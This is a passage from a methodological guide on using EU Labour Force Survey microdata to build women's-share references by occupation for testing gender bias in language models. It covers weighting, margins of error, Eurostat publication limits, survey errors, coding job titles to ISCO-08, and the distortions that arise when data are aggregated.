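If women take most of the longer leave, their share of an occupation falls. In an occupation with 500 women and 500 men, counting 50 of the women as not employed would reduce the women's share from 50% to 47.4%. A tester can't fully correct for this, because the quarterly files give no current occupation for people who are not employed. The effect should be small in most occupations, but it could matter in a country with long unpaid leave.

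#### Main jobs and second jobs

The survey asks about the hours and type of workplace of second jobs, but not the occupation. A teacher who coaches a football team at weekends is therefore counted only as a teacher. For occupations that many people do as a second job, the women's share is based only on people who do them as their main job, and the tester cannot add the others.

#### Age

The EU-LFS records employment status for people aged 15 to 89, but many published employment figures stop at 64. This cutoff excludes older workers, who may include many self-employed professionals from a generation in which fewer women entered these professions. There is no reason to exclude them from a general test, since a text can mention a doctor of any age.

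A tester can apply the age range 15 to 64 in every country. Exact ages are missing for some countries, including Ireland and the Netherlands, but the files give five-year age groups for every country, with a single top group for the oldest people in some. A narrower range is useful for checking a calculation against a published table or for testing texts about young workers.

#### Workers or hours

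Counting people gives a part-time worker the same influence as a full-time one. Suppose an office has six women who each clean for 20 hours a week and four men who each clean for 40. Women are 60% of the cleaners but do only 43% of the hours (120 out of 280).

The quarterly files include usual weekly hours in the main job, so a tester can calculate either the share of people or the share of hours, although Eurostat groups together everyone who works 80 hours or more. The share of people should be the reference, because most texts mention workers regardless of their hours, and published statistics on occupations usually count people. The share of hours has some merit when a text describes a chance encounter, since a visitor to an office is more likely to meet someone who works there all day. It should serve as a check in occupations where part-time work is common.

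#### Current workers or recent hires

An occupation's gender balance changes slowly because its workforce includes people who entered decades ago. If women have only recently begun to enter an occupation in large numbers, they will be a larger share of new recruits than of all workers. Recent recruits may be the more relevant population for testing a model that writes job advertisements or invents someone starting a career.

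The files record how many months ago each person started working for their current employer or became self-employed, so a tester could select those who started within the past 12 months. This group includes people who are not new to the occupation, such as an experienced nurse who has just changed hospitals. It also overrepresents workers who change jobs often and leaves far fewer respondents in each minor group. For most tests, this group is better as a supplementary comparison than as the main reference.

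### Who is outside the survey

The survey covers people who usually live in private households. Eurostat excludes people in institutions or other collective households, and people doing compulsory military service. Greece conscripts only men, so excluding conscripts raises women's measured share of the armed forces there. The exclusions should have little effect on most civilian occupations, but a tester should be cautious with occupations such as monk or nun, whose members often live where they work.

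Each country's labour force survey counts people who live there, even if they work elsewhere. A nurse who lives in France and commutes to a hospital in Luxembourg is in the French records. To cover the whole workforce of Luxembourg's hospitals, a tester would have to use the country-of-work variable to add commuters from neighbouring countries. For large countries, the difference is probably too small to justify the effort.

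#### How the survey records sex

The sex variable has codes only for male and female, with none for people who identify as neither or who don't answer. A labour reference built from these files therefore has no figure for non-binary workers and can't show whether a model mentions them too often or too rarely. It also gives no expected rate for neutral wording, such as "they" in English, because neutral wording is a language choice, not a category of worker. A tester should report neutral and non-binary outputs separately rather than count them as male or female.

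According to GESIS, another member of the household answered for 37% of the people in the 2022 yearly file. Relatives will seldom disagree about whether someone is male or female as the survey uses the terms, but they may describe the person's job less precisely. As a result, some workers could be recorded in a neighbouring occupation, which could change the share of women in both occupations.

#### Informal work

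Informal work includes jobs without a contract, social insurance or tax records. A labour force survey can cover it because its definition of employment does not require a contract. But some people hide undeclared work from interviewers, or don't think of occasional cleaning or childcare as a job.

The gap is larger in statistics from payroll or social insurance records, which contain only registered jobs. Suppose a country has 40,000 registered cleaners, 60% of them women, and 60,000 who work informally in private homes, 95% of them women. Women are 81% of all cleaners, but a reference built from payroll records would put them at 60%. A model whose output was 81% feminine would match the real workforce but appear to exaggerate the share of women.

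The problem is most serious where informal work is widespread, as in India, Nigeria and Kenya. Before using a national figure for such a country, a tester should find out whether it comes from a household survey or from administrative records. Even a household survey can leave some work out of its employment count. A woman who grows food only for her own family works for neither pay nor profit, so she doesn't count as employed, however many hours she works. If most people who farm in this way are women, women's official share of farmers will be lower than their share of everyone who farms.

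## Computing women's share and its margin of error

With the files in hand, a tester can calculate the women's share of every occupation in a country in a few lines of code:

1. Select the respondents who were employed in the reference week (code 1 of the labour status variable, ILOSTAT).
2. Group them by three-digit occupation code (ISCO08_3D).
3. In each group, add up the survey weights of the women.
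4. Divide that sum by the total weight of everyone in the group.

If wᵢ is respondent i's weight, and fᵢ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, the women's share p is:

p = Σ wᵢfᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a file contains five employed medical doctors:

| Doctor | Sex | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Woman | 150 |
| 2 | Woman | 200 |
| 3 | Woman | 250 |
| 4 | Man | 400 |
| 5 | Man | 500 |

Women make up three of the five records (60%), but their weights add up to 600 out of 1,500, so the women's share is 40%. The men in this file each represent more people, which would happen if interviewers had reached too few men and the statistical institute had raised men's weights to compensate. A tester who forgot the weights would wrongly conclude that most doctors in the country are women.

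Eurostat's user guide gives COEFFQ as the weight for quarterly files and COEFFY for yearly ones. The yearly files also contain weights for household analyses and for questions that countries ask only every second year or in special modules, but these do not suit a simple occupational share.

A tester who adds up four quarterly files gets about four times the number of workers. This doesn't affect women's share, because the factor of four cancels out. But the tester must divide the total by four before quoting it or checking it against a publication limit.

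Reproducing a published table, such as the number of employed women in each two-digit group, is a useful check before calculating 130 shares. Eurostat expects researchers who follow its approach to be able to replicate its detailed tables. Its "main indicators" are a poor check because Eurostat adjusts them for breaks in the series.

### Sampling error and the design effect

The women's share would have been slightly different if the interviewers had visited other households. This sampling error is small for estimates based on the whole survey. Insee's *Labour force survey 2023* (2025) puts the margin of error for the quarterly unemployment rate in mainland France at 0.3 percentage points. The margin is larger for a single occupation, which has far fewer respondents. Eurostat (2014) reports a quarterly sample of about 1.7 million people, or 0.3% of the participating countries' population.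 At that rate, an occupation with 20,000 workers would have about 60 respondents.

In a simple random sample of n people, the standard error of a share p, which measures how much the share typically varies from one sample to another, is √(p(1 − p)/n). Unequal weights make it larger, because the result depends heavily on a few respondents with large weights. The design effect is the factor by which the survey's design increases the variance, which is the square of the standard error. The statistician Leslie Kish devised an approximation that requires only the weights:

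design effect = n Σw² / (Σw)²

If all the weights are equal, the design effect is 1. For the five doctors, it is 5 × 535,000 / 1,500², or 1.19. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. For the five doctors, the effective sample size is about 4.2.

The tester then uses the effective sample size in place of n:

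standard error = √(p(1 − p) / effective sample size)

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

For example, an occupation with 240 respondents, a women's share of 62% and a design effect of 1.5 has an effective sample size of 240 / 1.5 = 160. The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 160), or 3.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 54.5% to 69.5%. If a model's output for this occupation were 67% feminine, the tester could not say that the model exaggerated the share of women, since the real share could well be 67%. The tester also has to account for the margin of error in the model's figure.

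#### Shares close to 0% or 100%

This interval works badly for very segregated occupations. In the extreme case, if none of an occupation's respondents are women, the standard error is zero and the interval implies certainty that the whole occupation is male. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96 and n as the effective sample size, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

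For a women's share of 4% and an effective sample of 100, the ordinary interval is 0.2% to 7.8%, while the Wilson interval is 1.6% to 9.8%. The difference matters for measures that divide by the women's share, because a reference of 0.2% would make almost any model appear to produce far too many women. Since the two intervals are almost the same for balanced occupations, a tester can use the Wilson interval throughout.

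### What Kish's formula misses

Kish's formula accounts for unequal weights but not for how respondents were chosen. According to Eurostat, the survey uses stratified two-stage cluster sampling in 21 countries. Typically, the institute divides the country into strata, such as regions, then draws small areas within each stratum and households within each area. Another ten countries use a one-stage version. People from the same cluster tend to resemble each other, so a second respondent from a cluster usually adds less information than one from elsewhere.

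The usual approximation is that clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of respondents per cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. For a single occupation such as nursing, m is close to 1 because few households contain two nurses. If households with any nurses have 1.1 on average and the correlation is 0.2, the variance rises by only 2%.

Clustering can also make the women's share more precise. If every farm in a country were run by one woman and one man, and interviewers always questioned both, the women's share among farmers would be exactly 50% in every sample. The correlation between the sexes of the two farmers on each farm would be −1, and the formula would give zero. Kish's formula would therefore overstate the error for occupations where many couples work together.

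The formula also doesn't account for calibration, the adjustment of weights to match population figures. Calibrating to the numbers of women and men makes the estimate of women's share of the whole population more precise, but it probably improves the estimate for a single occupation less, because the institutes are not required to calibrate to occupation.

#### Which design variables the files contain

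Fully calculating the margin of error requires the variables for the stratum, the primary and final sampling units, and the design weight (the weight before adjustments). Eurostat leaves all of these out of the scientific use files. It keeps household numbers, so a tester can at least allow for clustering within households.

A bootstrap can estimate the margin of error. The tester draws households at random from one quarterly file, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, and recalculates women's share of the occupation. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% interval. If this interval is close to the one from Kish's formula, the formula, which is simpler, is good enough for that occupation. Neither method accounts for the clustering of households within areas.

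National statistical offices have the full design information, and some publish error tables that can serve as a rough check. KSH's *Look-up table on quarterly sampling errors at 95% reliability*, from the Hungarian statistical office, gives these margins for estimates of the number of employed people in 2025:

| Estimated number employed | Margin of error | Margin as % of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
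| 5,000 | ± 2,525 | 51% |
| 50,000 | ± 6,652 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | ± 28,228 | 3% |

These margins apply to numbers of people, not shares. For a small group, the margin of a share near 50% should be roughly half the percentage in the last column, in percentage points. In Hungary, a women's share of 50% would then have a margin of about 25 points in an occupation with 5,000 workers and about 7 points in one with 50,000. If a tester's intervals for Hungarian occupations of these sizes are much narrower, the calculation is probably wrong.

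### Why four quarters are not four samples

Averaging four quarters reduces the sampling error less than averaging four independent samples of the same size would, because some people are interviewed in more than one quarter. The size of the reduction depends on how quickly a country replaces the people it interviews. *Anonymized EU-LFS Microdata for Research* (Mack, Lengerer and Dickhaut, 2016) reports that this varies considerably between countries.

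Suppose a country interviews each household in six consecutive quarters and replaces a sixth of the households every quarter. If each quarter's sample includes 240 nurses, the four files for a year contain 960 records of nurses but only 360 different people, 240 from the first quarter and 40 new ones from each of the other three.

Some of these nurses appear four times and others only once. Putting the number of appearances into Kish's formula as if it were a weight gives an effective sample of about 303. This assumes that the nurses stay in their occupation and answer every time. Unequal survey weights, with a design effect of 1.5, reduce it further to 202. For a women's share of 62%, the possible calculations compare as follows:

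| Calculation | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 160 | 54.5% to 69.5% |
| Four quarters, allowing for repeated interviews | 202 | 55.3% to 68.7% |
| Four quarters, treating every record as a new person | 640 | 58.2% to 65.8% |

Adding three more quarters of data narrows the interval by less than a percentage point on each side. The gain is larger in countries whose surveys replace households faster. Treating the records as independent would halve the interval's width and could make a chance difference between a model and the workforce look like bias.

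A tester can't fix this by finding each nurse's repeated interviews and counting her once. Eurostat randomises household numbers separately for each dataset, so the same household has different numbers in different files. Mack and colleagues offered guidance in 2016 on studying individuals over several quarters, but Eurostat says in its description of the December 2024 release that people cannot be traced across quarters or years.

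The files record whether an interview was a person's first, second or later one, so a tester can estimate how many different people the four files contain by counting the first interviews in the later quarters. A simpler and more cautious method is to calculate the share from all four quarters but base the interval on the average effective sample size of a single quarter. In the example, this gives an interval of 54.5% to 69.5%, which is slightly too wide.

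### What researchers may publish

Eurostat limits what researchers may report from the scientific use files, even in unpublished papers. One rule protects respondents' identities and the others keep out unreliable figures:

| Basis of the result | Rule |
|---|---|
| Three or fewer respondents | Do not publish |
| Weighted population below limit "a" | Do not publish |
| Weighted population between limits "a" and "b" | Publish with a warning about reliability |

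Eurostat's May 2024 guidelines, *Access to Confidential Data for Scientific Purposes (Scientific Use Files)*, ban only results from fewer than three respondents. The description of the December release also bans results from exactly three, so a tester should follow that newer, stricter rule.

The limits "a" and "b" are numbers of people in the population, and they vary by country, year and type of file. Eurostat's *Reliability limits* lists them for yearly data from 2008 to 2014. The limits for 2014 include:

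| Country | Limit "a" | Limit "b" |
|---|---|---|
| France | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Greece | 1,300 | 3,500 |
| Italy | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Germany | 5,000 | 5,000 |

An estimate of 10,000 workers could thus have been published without a warning for Greece but not at all for France. A tester should not apply these 2014 limits to newer data. Greece, for example, has since changed how it collects its yearly data. The current limits come with the microdata, in the folders named "datafileinfo". For a group of countries, the limit is the highest of the members' limits, so a combined figure for France and Greece in 2014 had to meet the French ones.

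#### Applying the limits to a share

The reliability rules are easy to apply to a number of workers but ambiguous for a percentage. The "population" behind a women's share could be everyone in the occupation or only the women. Under the 2014 limits, a French occupation with 100,000 workers, 10% of them women, passes if everyone is counted but fails if only the women are, because 10,000 is below the limit of 20,000.

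The stricter reading, which requires both sexes to reach 20,000, would remove many of the most segregated occupations. An occupation split equally needs 40,000 workers to qualify, while one that is 95% male needs 400,000. A tester should ask Eurostat which reading applies before publishing a table of shares. Testers would do best to apply the confidentiality rule to women and men separately, because publishing a 2% share of women beside a sample size of 50 reveals that the sample included only one woman.

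Leaving one occupation out of a table may not be enough to keep its number confidential. If a tester publishes the number of women in a two-digit group and in all but one of its minor groups, anyone can find the missing number by subtraction. The tester then also has to withhold either the number for a second minor group or the total.

An occupation can meet the limits and still have an imprecise women's share. Suppose a country's limit "b" is 40,000 and its yearly file has one record for every 1,000 residents. An occupation with 40,000 workers would need no warning but would have only about 40 respondents. Even without a design effect, a women's share of 50% would have a margin of error of 15 points. Testers therefore need their own precision rule, such as an effective sample of about 100, which keeps the margin within 10 points whatever the share.

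Publications must also acknowledge Eurostat as the source, give the survey, reference years, release date and version, and state that the authors alone are responsible for the conclusions.

### What to do with occupations that fail

If an occupation has too few respondents, the tester can merge it with a similar occupation, pool several years of data or drop it. Eurostat gives researchers figures that fall below its limits so that they can combine them into larger groups, provided the final tables meet its rules. Merging replaces the occupation's share with the average for the merged group, and pooling assumes that the share has changed little over the years. Both are usually better than dropping the occupation, which can distort the whole test.

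Suppose a test covers 100 occupations, and the model's output differs from the women's share by an average of 10 percentage points in the 80 largest and 25 in the 20 smallest. The average difference over all 100 is 13 points, but a tester who drops the small occupations will report 10. This result is too favourable to the model, and the tester could not detect the error from the remaining data.

Small occupations may differ from large ones in this way. Some are rare in texts as well as in the workforce, so a model has fewer examples to learn from. If the tester also drops occupations with too few women or too few men, the remaining occupations will be more balanced than the workforce as a whole, and the test will miss those where gender stereotypes may be strongest.

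Dropping occupations also complicates comparisons between countries. A translation system could appear less biased in French than in Greek only because the French reference excludes more of the difficult occupations. The tester should compare the two languages on the occupations with usable shares in both countries, then report the results for each full list separately.

The tester should set the rule for excluding occupations before seeing the model's outputs. Otherwise, the tester could too easily find a statistical reason to remove an inconvenient result. The published results should list the excluded occupations and give the percentage of test sentences they account for.

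### Errors that a larger sample does not reduce

The 95% interval covers only sampling error, the chance variation that comes from drawing a sample. Eurostat's quality reports, such as *Quality report of the European Union labour force survey 2021 & 2022*, document both sampling and other errors by country. For a labour reference, the main concerns are people who don't respond, people who answer for someone else and jobs that are given the wrong code.

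#### Non-response

Mack and colleagues report response rates from 31% in Luxembourg to 97% in Germany. A low rate doesn't necessarily distort the women's share. If half of the female nurses and half of the male nurses respond, the women's share of nurses stays the same.

Women's measured share of an occupation is wrong when women and men in it respond at different rates. If an occupation has equal numbers of women and men, but 60% of the women and 50% of the men respond, women will be 54.5% of the respondents. Calibration corrects this if the same gap exists throughout the population, because it raises the weights of all men. It can't correct a gap that exists in only one occupation, for example because the men in it work more night shifts and are harder to reach.

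#### Proxy answers

In a proxy interview, one person answers for another. In France, this can happen when someone is unable or unwilling to respond, according to Insee's *Labour force survey 2022* (2026).

Excluding proxy answers, which the files mark, can distort the women's share. If women answer for their husbands more often than husbands answer for their wives, the exclusion removes more men than women. In an occupation with 50 women and 50 men, where relatives answered for 20 of the women and 30 of the men, the women's share would rise from 50% to 60% even if every answer were correct.

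A better check is to compare the occupation codes from proxy answers with those from people answering for themselves, separately for women and men. If proxies place men in vague categories such as "other clerical workers" much more often than men place themselves there, the proxy answers may be moving men out of their real occupations. The comparison can't prove this, because men who are hard to reach may also do different jobs.

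#### Miscoded occupations

Someone who describes their job as "engineer" could be a civil engineer, a software developer or a repair technician. If the coder chooses wrongly, the person counts towards the women's share of the wrong occupation. When a fraction e of the people recorded in an occupation really belong elsewhere, the measured share is:

measured share = (1 − e) × real share + e × women's share among the miscoded people

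Suppose 5% of the people recorded as electricians really have other jobs, and 60% of those people are women. If the real share of women among electricians is 2%, the measured share is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%, or 4.9%. With the same errors in an occupation where the real share is 50%, the measured share would be only 50.5%.

Miscoding therefore tends to make the most segregated occupations look more mixed than they are. A model whose output for electricians was 2% feminine would match the real workforce, but compared with the survey estimate of 4.9% it would appear to produce fewer than half as many women as it should. Pooling more years would narrow the interval around 4.9% without bringing the estimate closer to 2%. Using broader occupational groups reduces the problem, because a mistake between two unit groups has no effect when both belong to the same minor group.

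## Matching job titles to codes and choosing the level of detail

Survey staff assign codes to respondents' jobs, but the tester has to assign them to the job titles in the test. If a title gets the wrong code, the tester compares a model's output for one occupation with the share of women in another, and a larger survey sample won't reveal the mistake.

### From a word to a code

ISCO-08 divides secretaries between two minor groups. Minor group 412 contains a single unit group, general secretaries (4120). World Of Taxonomy, a website that reproduces official classifications, includes "secretary" and "typing secretary" in its examples for 4120. Minor group 334 contains legal secretaries (3342), administrative and executive secretaries (3343), medical secretaries (3344) and office supervisors (3341). According to Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Unit Group 3343 Administrative And Executive Secretaries*,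 3343 also covers personal assistants and court reporters. A tester can choose between these codes by looking up "secretary" in an index, reading the definitions, or having software compare texts.

#### Index lookup

An index lists job titles with their codes. In the ILO's *Alphabetical Index of Occupational Titles*, made for the older ISCO-88, "ambulance man" and "ambulance woman" share one code, while "analyst" has several. For tests in other languages, WageIndicator's *Occupations* describes a database of job titles in 58 languages, with ISCO-08 codes.

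Looking up "secretary" in the index gives 4120. The EU's list of occupations, ESCO, also links the word to 4120, according to World Of Taxonomy. But an index lookup uses only the job title and ignores the rest of the sentence. A test sentence might read, "The secretary supervised two clerks and took the minutes in parliament." Both tasks are in the definition of 3343, so 4120 would be the wrong code.

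#### Hand coding

A human coder can read the whole sentence and compare it with the code definitions. This is slow for a large survey but not for a bias test. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) puts an expert's pace at about 2,700 job descriptions a month, so a list of 100 titles should take about a day.

Coders often disagree about which code fits a job. In AsiaLymph, a health study whose job descriptions Langezaal and colleagues used, coding centres agreed on the four-digit code for only 51% to 56% of jobs. Descriptions are often two to four words long, and most have no single correct code. At least two people should code the titles independently, without seeing the share of women in each occupation. The tester should publish the codes and the rate of agreement.

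If a title still has two plausible codes, the tester can compare the model's output with the figures for both. Suppose women are 92% of workers in code 334 and 96% in code 412, and a model's output for "secretary" is 60% feminine. The model produces too few women by either reference, so the choice of code doesn't affect the conclusion. If the output were 94% feminine, the model would produce too many women by the first reference and too few by the second, and the tester should report that the result is unclear.

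#### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. To code a title, the software computes an embedding a for the title and an embedding b for each ISCO-08 description. It then picks the description with the highest cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A job title alone gives the software little text to compare. *GOSt-MT* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues) therefore used a language model to write a short description of each job before matching. The description for "doctor" included "diagnoses and treats illnesses and injuries", which is much closer to the wording of an ISCO-08 definition. A later translation study by Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues rejected matches with a similarity below 0.8. A threshold like this removes words that are not occupations,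 but it can't show which of two similar codes, such as 3343 and 4120, is correct.

Langezaal and colleagues combined this kind of search with a language model. Their system searched the ISCO-88 coding index for the 30 most promising codes, and the language model reordered them and chose one. They tested it on 36,062 job descriptions and compared it with older tools, of which CASCOT was the most accurate:

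| Digits | Correct codes, new system | Correct codes, CASCOT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 64.7% | 51.4% |
| 3 | 55.8% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 42.6% | 26.0% |

"Correct" here means agreeing with the human coders, who often disagreed with each other, so a perfect score was unrealistic. Accuracy also varied greatly between occupations. The system coded 95.1% of primary school teachers correctly but only 2.3% of bookkeepers, and it coded more than half of the bookkeepers as accounting clerks, which is a lower skill level. "Bookkeeper" poses the same problem as "secretary" because it covers jobs in two major groups.

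The initial search ranked the correct code first for 34.5% of the descriptions but included it among the 30 candidates for 87.8%. For a bias test, software is therefore more useful for shortlisting codes than for choosing the final one.

A language model asked to write the code directly can also produce one that doesn't exist. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) used language models to assign US occupation codes to online résumés. The models sometimes made up codes, so the method needed a further step to match these to real ones. Newer models may do this less often, but checking every code against the official list takes almost no time.

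### When the coding itself is biased

Many languages have separate masculine and feminine job titles, and software may give them different codes. *Mind the Gap* (Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter, 2025) tested this in German. From a telephone survey of 1,415 adults, the researchers took 39 job titles that respondents had given in both forms, such as *Lehrer* and *Lehrerin* (male and female teacher). Five embedding models compared each title with the entries in Germany's national classification, which has 1,286 categories, and suggested the five closest codes. The researchers repeated the test with seven versions of the entries, made from different combinations of descriptions, tasks and example titles.

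The masculine and feminine forms of a job title should receive the same five suggestions. Between 54% and 82% of the pairs differed in at least one suggestion, depending on the model and the version of the entries. The suggestions for *Autor* (male author) included composer and publishing manager, while those for *Autorin* (female author) included editor and notary.

These percentages overstate how often the final code would change, since one difference among five suggestions is enough to count. For example, *Autor* and *Autorin* had the same first suggestion. A more direct measure is how often the correct code was among the five. OpenAI's model included it for 62% of titles on average and usually did better with feminine titles. The largest gap was 72% against 54%, or seven titles out of 39. IBM's model was mostly balanced, but with one version of the entries it did 15 points better with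 masculine titles. The gaps for the other three models were below 10 points and changed direction between versions, so Kononykhina and colleagues think they could be noise.

Good evidence shows that automatic coding can depend on grammatical gender, but the evidence on how large the effect is and which gender it favours is weak. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and results could differ for ISCO-08 or other languages.

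If coding software treats masculine and feminine job titles even slightly differently, using it on a model's outputs can distort a bias test. Suppose a system translates 100 English sentences about authors into German, using *Autor* in 50 and *Autorin* in 50. If the software codes ten of the *Autorin* sentences as editors, only 90 sentences about authors remain, 40 of them feminine. This coding error alone lowers the measured feminine rate for authors from 50% to 44% and adds ten feminine sentences to the count for editors.

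To avoid this, the tester should code the gender-neutral English title before running the system and keep that code for every translation. This isn't possible when a model writes a German story and chooses the character's job itself, but the tester can code the masculine and feminine forms of each title and resolve any differences by hand. The tester should also leave the character's name and pronouns out of the text given to the coding software. Kononykhina and colleagues describe an earlier study of English biographies in which such details skewed predictions of people's occupations.

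The labour force survey reference could have the same flaw if a statistical institute used such software to code survey answers. The software would assign women and men who do the same work to different occupations, and the share of women in both would be wrong. Manual classification has had a similar problem. Kononykhina and colleagues cite research showing that earlier German classifications covered men's work more accurately than women's.

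### Titles that fit no single code

"Scientist" has no code of its own in ISCO-08. Physicists and chemists are in minor group 211, biologists in 213, and economists and sociologists in 263, which also includes social workers, psychologists and clergy. A reference for "scientist" depends on which of these the tester includes.

Suppose a country has 20,000 workers in group 211, 30% of them women, and 30,000 in group 213, 60% of them women. Women make up 48% of the two groups combined. If group 263 has 100,000 workers, 75% of them women, adding it raises the reference share to 66%. Most of that increase could come from social workers, whom few readers would call scientists.

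*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* has the same difficulty with other common words. It matches "engineer" to all US architecture and engineering occupations, and "teacher" to all education, training and library occupations. That second category includes university teachers, although "professor" is a separate title in the same test. "Entrepreneur" has no category, so the study uses "managers, all other" instead. These choices are reasonable for finding a broad pattern across 15 occupations, but the gap for any one of these words is weak evidence about the model.

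The best solution is to replace a broad title with specific ones, such as "chemist" and "biologist", before running the test. If the test has to use "scientist", perhaps because users often do, the tester should calculate the reference with both a narrow and a broad definition and report both results. "Entrepreneur" is better left out of a comparison by occupation, because it describes someone's relationship to a business and not a set of tasks.

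#### Occupations newer than ISCO-08

Some job titles have no code because the job barely existed when experts adopted ISCO-08 in 2007. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues give "content creator" and "prompt engineer" as examples. The ILO is preparing a revision, and in a 2022 presentation it listed adding emerging occupations and dealing with obsolete ones among the tasks. In a 2023 presentation, it named information technology, the environment, e-commerce and social media as areas with new occupations. *Official Statistics in the AI Era* (2026), a conference paper, describes growing pressure on statistical offices to modernise their classifications as AI changes jobs.

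Labour force surveys give every worker a code, including people in new occupations. They may put a prompt engineer in a group for software workers whose jobs fit nowhere else. The share of women in that group is an average over many kinds of work and could be far from the share among prompt engineers. A tester can still report how often a model portrays prompt engineers as women and compare the result with parity, but should leave this occupation out of the comparison with labour statistics.

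### Converting national classifications

Testers who use US or UK statistics need a crosswalk, a table that links the codes of one classification to those of another. The two countries use different national systems, although both are called the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC). The UK's SOC 2020 follows the same principles as ISCO-08, according to *GOSt-MT*, but its groups may have different boundaries.

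SOC 2020 and ISCO-08 group secretaries differently. SOC 2020 has a category for "personal assistants and other secretaries". ISCO-08 puts personal assistants in 3343 and general secretaries in 4120, so the British category covers parts of two minor groups. If the British category has 10,000 workers, 95% of them women, a crosswalk could assign 5,000 to each minor group. Both halves would then be 95% women, even if the real shares were 98% and 92%, so the extra rows in the table would add no information about gender.

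Crosswalks can also omit partial matches. World Of Taxonomy's *ISCO-08 3343 to SOC 2018* lists only one US equivalent for code 3343, administrative and executive secretaries, but that code also includes court reporters, whom the US system classifies separately.

Conversion works best when several detailed national categories fit entirely within one ISCO-08 group. The tester can then calculate the group's share of women by dividing the total number of women in those categories by the total number of workers. If a national category spans two ISCO-08 groups, merging the groups is safer than guessing how to split the category.

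Testers don't need a crosswalk if the whole comparison concerns one country. To test English texts about British workers, for example, they can assign SOC 2020 codes directly to the job titles and use the UK figures for the matching unit groups. Testers should record which version of a classification they used, because the US system is due for revision in 2028, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification*.

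### What each level hides

More detailed codes separate occupations that broader codes combine, but they leave fewer respondents in each group. The table uses the Greek yearly file for 2022 and assumes, as before, that 40% of its records belong to people in work. The margins of error are for a women's share of 50% and ignore the design effect, so the real ones would be wider.

| Digits | Average respondents per group | Margin of error | Example of what the level hides |
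|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,170 | ± 3 points | Engineers and primary school teachers are both "professionals" |
| 2 | 272 | ± 6 points | Doctors and midwives are both "health professionals" |
| 3 | 90 | ± 10 points | Nurses and midwives have the same code |
| 4 | 27 | ± 19 points | Surgeons and paediatricians are both specialist doctors |

A few large occupations, such as shop sales assistants, account for many of the respondents, so most occupations have fewer than the average number. Even if Eurostat released four-digit codes, a single year of Greek data would include too few respondents to provide a reference for most of the 436 unit groups.

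The women's share can vary widely between occupations in the same broad group, such as health professionals. *GOSt-MT* gives the women's share of doctors as 43.5% in Greece in 2022, 47.5% in France in 2021 and 49.4% in the UK in 2023. It gives the share among midwives as 100%, although that figure probably reflects rounding or a small sample. A single two-digit reference for health professionals could not fit both occupations. Even at three digits, midwives are grouped with nurses, who far outnumber them. A model that made 88% of midwives women could match the three-digit reference closely and still greatly overstate the share of men among midwives.

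#### Why broad groups look mixed

Averaging over different occupations moves the women's share towards the middle. De Ruijter, de Ruijter and Jacobs (2009), in *Paper on gender bias in the EurOccupations database*, ran into this problem when they classified occupations using labour force survey data from six European countries. They counted an occupation as mixed if its women's share was within 25 percentage points of the women's share of the whole labour force, or between 19% and 69% overall.

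De Ruijter and colleagues found that 46% of their 160 key occupations were gender-mixed when they used three-digit data. When they used one-digit data for a longer list of 1,499 occupations, 55% were mixed and only 13% were female-dominated. The lists differ, so the level of detail may not explain the whole change, but they warn that three-digit data overestimate the number of mixed occupations and that one-digit data do so severely. Coarse labour data therefore make occupations look closer to parity than they are, and a bias test that uses them as its reference would make a model that reproduced the real segregation appear to exaggerate it.

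They also suspected that classifications divide men's work more finely than women's. Of the 160 key occupations, 49 were male-dominated and 37 female-dominated. This is weak evidence, because they had chosen occupations to cover a range of gender ratios and had only three-digit data. If they are right, though, an average that counts every occupation equally gives male-dominated work too much weight, and a model that always chose the masculine would score better than it should. Testers can check for this by also reporting an average weighted by the number of workers in each occupation.

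### Tests at four digits, references at three

Test writers often use the four-digit level because its unit groups come with specific job titles. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues wrote roughly 22 texts for each of the 436 unit groups, but their labour reference data were coded to only three digits. Combining a model's four-digit outputs to match three-digit data can create a gap between the two that the model did not cause.

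Suppose a minor group contains two unit groups:

| | Workers | Women's share | Test texts | Feminine outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit group A | 9,000 | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| Unit group B | 1,000 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Whole minor group | 10,000 | 83% | 200 | 110 (55%) |

The model reproduces the women's share of each unit group exactly. But half the texts are about unit group B, which has only a tenth of the workers, so the model's overall share of women is 55%. The reference share is 83%, so the model looks biased towards men by 28 percentage points.

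For a model that reproduces every unit group exactly, the false gap is:

false gap = Σ (share of texts − share of workers) × women's share

In the example, the gap is (0.5 − 0.9) × 90 + (0.5 − 0.1) × 20, or −28 points. The gap disappears if the texts are spread across the unit groups in the same proportions as the workers, or if every unit group has the same share of women.

The same mismatch can hide a real bias. If a model's output were 100% feminine for unit group A and 66% for B, its overall rate would be 83%, exactly matching the workforce. But its feminine share for B would be more than three times the actual share of women in that group.

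#### Weighting the outputs by employment

If a finer national source gives the number of workers in each unit group, the tester can weight the model's outputs by those numbers. In the example, the weighted rate is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20, or 83%, which matches the reference. The source, such as a census or register, doesn't need separate figures for women and men. Writing nine times as many texts about unit group A as about B would have the same effect, but weighting is easier and keeps enough texts about B to study it separately.

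The weights have to be reasonably accurate. If the national source put 80% of the workers in A instead of 90%, the weighted rate would be 76% and the model would appear to fall short by 7 points. The error grows with the difference between the model's outputs for the unit groups. With outputs of 90% and 80%, the same mistake would change the result by only one point.

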